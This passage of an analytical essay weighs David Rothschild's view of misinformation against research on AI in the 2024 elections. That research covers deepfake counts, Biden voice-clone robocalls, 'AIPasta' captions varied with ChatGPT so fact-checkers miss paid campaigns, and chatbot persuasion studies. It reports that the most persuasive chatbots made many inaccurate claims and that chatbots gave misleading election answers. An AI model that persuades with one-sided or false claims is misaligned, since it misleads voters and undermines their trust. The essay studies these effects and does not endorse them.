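Two of Rothschild's own findings should make him cautious about how much news coverage affects votes. His launch post reported that both Democrats and Republicans had learned a lot about Trump's legal troubles, but Trump still won. And if many voters chose Trump because of the economy, as Gardiner and Rothschild say, they did so after months in which it rarely led the news, so they may have been reacting to their grocery bills rather than to news coverage. Rothschild, Watts and Wang admit that proving causes in one-off historical events is "essentially impossible", though they still think the email coverage plausibly swung the 2016 election.

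Jennifer Allen, Watts and David Rand provided better evidence on beliefs in a 2024 *Science* study that did not involve Rothschild. In randomized experiments, they showed thousands of people headlines from 130 stories about Covid vaccines and measured the effect on their willingness to get vaccinated. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), they used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 links that were widely viewed on Facebook in early 2021. They then combined each prediction with the number of people who had viewed the link.

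Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation were more harmful per view, but they received only 8.7 million of 2.7 billion views. According to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report from the University of Minnesota, the researchers estimated that flagged links lowered willingness to get vaccinated by 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user, and unflagged stories casting doubt on vaccines by 2.28 points, 46 times as much. The most viewed link, a Chicago Tribune story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination, had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who see a headline on Facebook never click on it.

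This strongly supports Rothschild's view that accurate stories can do more damage than false ones. It gives less support for blaming mainstream outlets in particular, because "unflagged" also covers whatever fact-checkers missed on fringe sites. Low-credibility websites received 5.1% of all views, 17 times the share of flagged links. The study also measured intentions to get vaccinated rather than actual vaccinations, and Allen describes its estimate of 3 million lost vaccinations as "back-of-the-envelope" in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024). The findings are even harder to apply to elections, because people in early 2021 were making up their minds about a new vaccine, whereas voters in 2024 had known Biden and Trump for years.

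### Mainstream news and AI fakes

Television may have done more than using AI to make people afraid of AI fakes. For *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation* (2025), Yan, Morrow and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults in August 2023. Of these, 83.4% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would spread misinformation in the 2024 presidential election. People who had used tools such as ChatGPT were about as likely to worry as people who had not. The odds of worrying were 1.47 times as high among people who got news about AI from television as among those who did not. For example, if 80% of people who did not get AI news from television worried, about 85% of those who did would worry.

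This fits Rothschild's complaint that journalists exaggerate the dangers of new media. He told Undark that they do so because it makes a good story and because blaming algorithms suggests an easy fix. But the survey shows only a correlation. It was strongest among people over 65, who may worry more about new technology whatever they watch. The researchers also did not examine television's coverage of AI. Their estimate for print news was almost as high as for television, but it was not statistically significant.

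Rothschild is not known to have studied whether mainstream outlets mostly spread AI fakes or correct them. Haider and colleagues note that these outlets usually check facts and so are seldom the original source of fake news. The Detector can't answer the question because it doesn't analyze video and labels any sentence that makes a factual claim "fact", whether or not the claim is true.

The closest case in his work did not depend on AI. In the September debate, Trump claimed that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. The moderator corrected him on air, and Reuters and the Associated Press debunked the claim, but someone still made a bomb threat in Springfield two days later. Rothschild and Gardiner wanted the press to pursue the story as evidence of Trump's unfitness, for as long as it had pursued Biden's frailty. That is hard to reconcile with the *Nature*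 article's goal of discouraging the press from amplifying falsehoods, because even a critical story repeats the claim. A broadcaster that shows a deepfake to debunk it faces the same difficulty, because many viewers will be seeing the fake for the first time.

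## Whether generative AI changes the argument

Most of the evidence behind Rothschild's argument dates from before 2023, when making a convincing fake video still took skill or money. It now takes minutes, which could matter even if demand for false stories has not grown. Several researchers, including a colleague of Rothschild's at Microsoft, warned before the 2024 elections that it would.

### The critics' case

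On the day *Nature* published the article by Budak and colleagues, it also ran a comment titled "Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think". Its authors argued that concern about an "expected blizzard of election-related misinformation" was justified because false information can increase polarization and undermine trust in elections. Undark asked Rothschild about the sentence in which they made this argument. The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky, who co-wrote the comment, had reviewed Budak and colleagues' article for the journal.

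Rothschild answered that he didn't necessarily think the comment was wrong, but he couldn't see "who they're yelling at" because he knew of no large movement to trivialize misinformation. So he thought the two sides were talking past each other.

That is about half right. *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored* (Ecker, Tay and colleagues, 2024) made the comment's case at more length in December. It rejects the claim that misinformation is too rare to matter, a claim close to what Rothschild says about the typical user, and argues that misinformation is common enough under "reasonably inclusive definitions". If such a definition covers accurate but misleading news, Rothschild would probably agree, since he makes that complaint about the New York Times. The disagreement about causes is harder to resolve. Ecker and colleagues hold that misinformation changes important beliefs and behaviour.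 *Misinformation is a symptom*, a reply from more sceptical researchers, accepts that false claims give mistaken beliefs their particular form, such as the idea that vaccines cause autism, but denies that this makes them the cause of vaccine refusal.

*Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?* (2024) is a written debate between Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, and Chris McIsaac of the R Street Institute, a think tank. Farid said that AI fakes would certainly affect the election, though he couldn't say how much. He argued that a fake need not sway millions of people, because tens of thousands of votes in a few states had decided the last two presidential elections. He cited Slovakia's 2023 election as a warning. Two days before the vote, a fake recording of the pro-NATO candidate, Michal Šimečka,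 talking about rigging the election spread online. Šimečka had led the polls by four points and lost to Robert Fico by five. Farid conceded that nobody can say how much of that nine-point swing came from the recording.

The recording may have changed very little. Rothschild's rule is that a 3-point margin of error is really 7, so a 4-point lead was never safe. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay also point out in *Don't Panic Yet* (2025) that pro-Russian feeling and distrust of institutions in Slovakia helped Fico and made the recording easier to believe. But none of this rules out an effect of a point or two, which would be enough to change the result of a closer race.

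Madeleine Daepp, a senior researcher at Microsoft Research, was less interested in deepfakes than Farid was. In *Generative AI and Plural Governance* (2024), a talk at a Microsoft event in March, she said that democracy was "actively threatened by generative AI's misuse". She and a colleague had gone to Taiwan to meet fact-checkers, journalists and officials. She worried most about software that turns written propaganda into thousands of videos, and about foreign groups that can post about a natural disaster or a politician's gaffe as it happens, in a language they don't speak. Her talk is also relevant to the Microsoft question, since it shows that the company's researchers were free to warn about a product it sells.

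### Cheaper fakes and exposure

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, checked the fears against actual cases. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they examined every use of AI that the magazine WIRED had recorded in the 2024 elections worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. In one of these, a California candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. They estimated that each of the other 39 would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, for example by hiring a voice actor or someone good with Photoshop. They also cite the News Literacy Project, which found seven times as many cheap fakes (made without AI) as AI fakes in the misinformation it tracked about the US election.

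Kapoor and Narayanan explain this as Rothschild might. They argue that people look for material that fits what they already think, that plenty of it existed before AI, and that new fakes compete for the same viewers. Simon and Altay make the same argument and cite Budak and colleagues for it. They add that more supply changes what people see only if some demand was going unmet.

The counts they collected from 2024 are low. Researchers who studied 2 million WhatsApp messages in India found AI content in fewer than two dozen of the 1,858 that had gone viral. The Alan Turing Institute confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, and 11 in the European and French elections combined. In Bangladesh, deepfakes made up 1.9% of the content that professional fact-checkers examined.

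Most of these figures fall short of Rothschild's own standard because they count fakes, which measures exposure no better than counting shares does. Sixteen viral items could have reached a few thousand people or most of the country. The counts also omit anything nobody recognized as AI, which probably includes the best fakes and a lot of text. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that WIRED's list may have many gaps. The German Marshall Fund's list, which starts a few months earlier, has 133 entries.

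The best-known American case fits the demand argument badly. Before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, voters received phone calls in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice asked them not to vote. They had not sought out the fake. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that an impersonator could have recorded the same message. They also note that the Federal Communications Commission fined the perpetrator $6 million, that rules against such calls are years old, and that nobody knows whether this one stopped anyone from voting. These are good reasons to doubt that AI was essential, but they don't support the claim that false content mostly reaches people who want it. A fake message that discourages voting can also do harm without changing anyone's opinion of a candidate.

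The cost estimates have a different problem, which is that they don't account for volume. A few hundred dollars is cheap for one fake, but a thousand fakes at $300 each would cost $300,000, and with AI they cost almost nothing. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) examines this kind of bulk use through interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India around the two countries' 2024 elections. The interviewees in both countries included people who fight disinformation, and those in India also included influencers and consultants who make political content.

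Their interviewees, too, had seen few deceptive deepfakes. But Daepp and colleagues reject the explanation that demand for misinformation was already met. Indian creators told them they feared prosecution and damage to their reputations, so they made their AI work obviously artificial or flattering to its subject. One consultant had an image made "more cartoony" because people who liked the message did not care whether the picture was real. Fact-checkers said use of one company's voice-cloning software fell after the company began charging a dollar a month. Daepp and colleagues think the payment details deterred people by making them traceable. If that is right, deceptive deepfakes were rare in 2024 partly because of law enforcement and records that identified users, which anonymous or foreign operators have little reason to fear.

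In the same interviews, an influencer described using ChatGPT to write many different captions for one hashtag campaign so that fact-checkers would not spot it as paid work. Daepp and colleagues call this "AIPasta", after the older practice of copying and pasting one message many times. They cite experiments in which people were more likely to take the varied posts for a real consensus. The posts need not contain anything false, and no list of deepfakes would include them. Studies that count visits to disreputable websites would also miss them because the posts appear on ordinary platforms.

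Fact-checkers in Taiwan also saw content farms, which build audiences to sell them, moving from text into video. Few of the fact-checkers interviewed were active on short-video platforms. Rothschild's remark that researchers will have to monitor short videos matters most here, because much of his own data comes from desktop browsers. Interviews can establish that people use these methods and why, but not how many voters saw the resulting content, and Daepp and colleagues did not interview audiences.

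### Paid political ads

American campaigns made only modest use of AI in 2024. Simon and Altay cite a report by Higher Ground Labs, a Democratic-aligned group, which found that most campaign teams used it only for low-stakes tasks such as drafting emails and social media posts. Paid ads could spread AI-made video much more widely, since spending in the whole 2024 US election cycle exceeded $15 billion.

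Advertising is an awkward case for Rothschild's argument because an AI-made ad doesn't need an audience that wants it. Campaigns pay to show ads to people who did not ask for them, and they target voters who might change their minds.

Research on older ads suggests that reaching such voters would do little to change their votes, though. Simon and Altay cite a review of 40 field experiments that put the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections at zero. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters were shown an average of 754 ads each over eight months, and the ads had only small effects on turnout. Replacing stock footage with AI footage shouldn't change that, but a convincing video of a candidate saying something he never said might, since viewers could take it as evidence rather than advertising.

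### Chatbots that argue

A chatbot can answer each voter's objections, which no earlier propaganda could do cheaply. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* and later published in *Science*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

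The average version moved people by 9.4 points. Talking with GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it wrote, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point. Telling the model to use many facts and much evidence worked much better. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot combining everything that worked would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who initially disagreed.

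However, almost 30% of the claims made by the most persuasive versions were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The falsehoods seem to have been a side effect of making so many claims, because instructing one model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. A chatbot that persuades people with many mostly accurate but one-sided facts is doing roughly what Rothschild accuses newspapers of doing when they select what to report.

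Opinions about a famous politician are harder to shift. The companion study in *Nature*, by Lin, Rand and colleagues, recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election and assigned each to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both studies by Vargiu and Nai (2025), puts the effect at 2 to 3 points on a 100-point preference scale, about a third of which lasted a month. Scientific American quoted a description of this as "not a huge effect", though it is more than political ads usually achieve. The effects reached double digits in a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, a subject on which voters probably had weaker opinions. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports shifts of 10 points or more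 among opposition voters in many cases across the two papers.

A 2-point move on a preference scale does not mean that 2% of people changed their vote, because someone whose support for Harris rises from 20 to 23 still votes for Trump.

People might not have these conversations outside a study. The researchers recruited the participants, assigned them a chatbot and, in the *Nature* study, told them it would try to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their paid volunteers could have stopped after two turns but went on for seven on average, which suggests some interest. They also say it is unclear whether people would sustain such demanding discussions in ordinary life. Rothschild's findings on audience demand suggest a further obstacle. The chatbots in the *Nature* study had their largest effects on people who opposed the candidate, but the people most likely to open a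 pro-Harris chatbot are Harris supporters. If one voter in twenty talked to such a bot and kept a one-point shift, the average shift across the electorate would be a twentieth of a point.

That reasoning works for a chatbot that openly belongs to a campaign, but not for a general assistant that people already use and that leans one way, or for an account that hides what it is. The technology is also improving. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than human experts in written conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues had already used extra training to make a small, freely available model roughly as persuasive as GPT-4o, so a campaign would not need a large AI lab's help.

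### Doubt about real evidence

Deepfakes could also do damage among people who never see one. A politician caught on tape can say that the recording is AI-generated, and the more convincing fakes become, the more believable the excuse is. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend. Farid thought this effect was perhaps more insidious than deception itself, because the technology's existence casts doubt on any visual evidence. He saw the harm as "a million cuts" to public trust rather than a single decisive event. Even Kapoor and Narayanan, who play down AI's role in political misinformation, list the liar's dividend as a real danger.

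Rothschild's exposure figures have no bearing on this. The excuse works if voters believe that fakes are everywhere, whether or not they are.

The evidence so far is thin. Simon and Altay cite limited findings that politicians can benefit from such denials, but doubt that AI makes them much more effective than ordinary lies, since partisans already tend to accept their own side's excuses. They also describe a small German experiment in which people who had watched a deepfake rated all types of media as less credible, even after learning that the clip was fake. The participants saw only one short clip and the researchers did not follow up with them, so the doubt may have faded soon afterward.

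In an April 2024 survey, more than three-quarters of Americans expected deceptive uses of AI to affect the result of the presidential election. McIsaac took this as a hopeful sign that voters were on their guard, but voters who are on guard against fakes may also dismiss genuine recordings. There was a hint in the 2023 survey of American adults that news coverage is one source of the worry about AI. If so, journalists who warn of a flood of deepfakes may be helping liars pass off genuine recordings as fake. That would fit Rothschild's view of the press, although he is not known to have made the point.

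### When the chatbot is the source

In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, a 2023 study, Spatharioti, Rothschild and two colleagues tested what happens when people get their facts from a language model. They asked participants to research and compare products, randomly assigning them either an ordinary search engine or a search tool based on a language model. The people with the language model finished faster, asked fewer but more complex questions and enjoyed the experience more. When the model was reliable, their decisions were about as accurate as the other group's, but they tended to rely on it even when it was wrong. In a second experiment, colour-coded highlighting of doubtful information helped people catch many more of the errors.

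This experiment is the most direct evidence from Rothschild's work that AI could mislead people who are not looking for anything false. His argument about demand does not apply to them, because a person who asks a chatbot how to register to vote wants the right answer. The experiment also casts some doubt on Simon and Altay's argument that people cope well with the mistakes of friends and relatives and will cope with a chatbot's too. They may be right about opinions, since a committed Republican will not change sides over one odd answer. But registration deadlines and polling places are more like the product details in the experiment, because people have no prior view of them that would protect against a wrong answer.

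Simon and Altay cite an early 2024 test by Proof News and the Institute for Advanced Study in which five AI models often gave inaccurate or misleading answers about the US election. Google and OpenAI later restricted election questions, according to Kapoor and Narayanan. Few people relied on chatbots for news. The share was 5% in an international survey in 2024 and 7% in a larger one in 2025. Today's models are much better, but that may also have a drawback, because people have less reason to check a source that is usually right.

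Rothschild expects people to rely more on generative AI. *The Agentic Economy*, which he co-wrote, describes AI agents that would repackage the news for each reader. Software would then make the choices of topic and emphasis that he criticizes editors for, and those choices would vary by reader. His Media Bias Detector can measure which stories the New York Times selects because everyone sees the same homepage, but a chatbot's answers are private unless users or companies share them.
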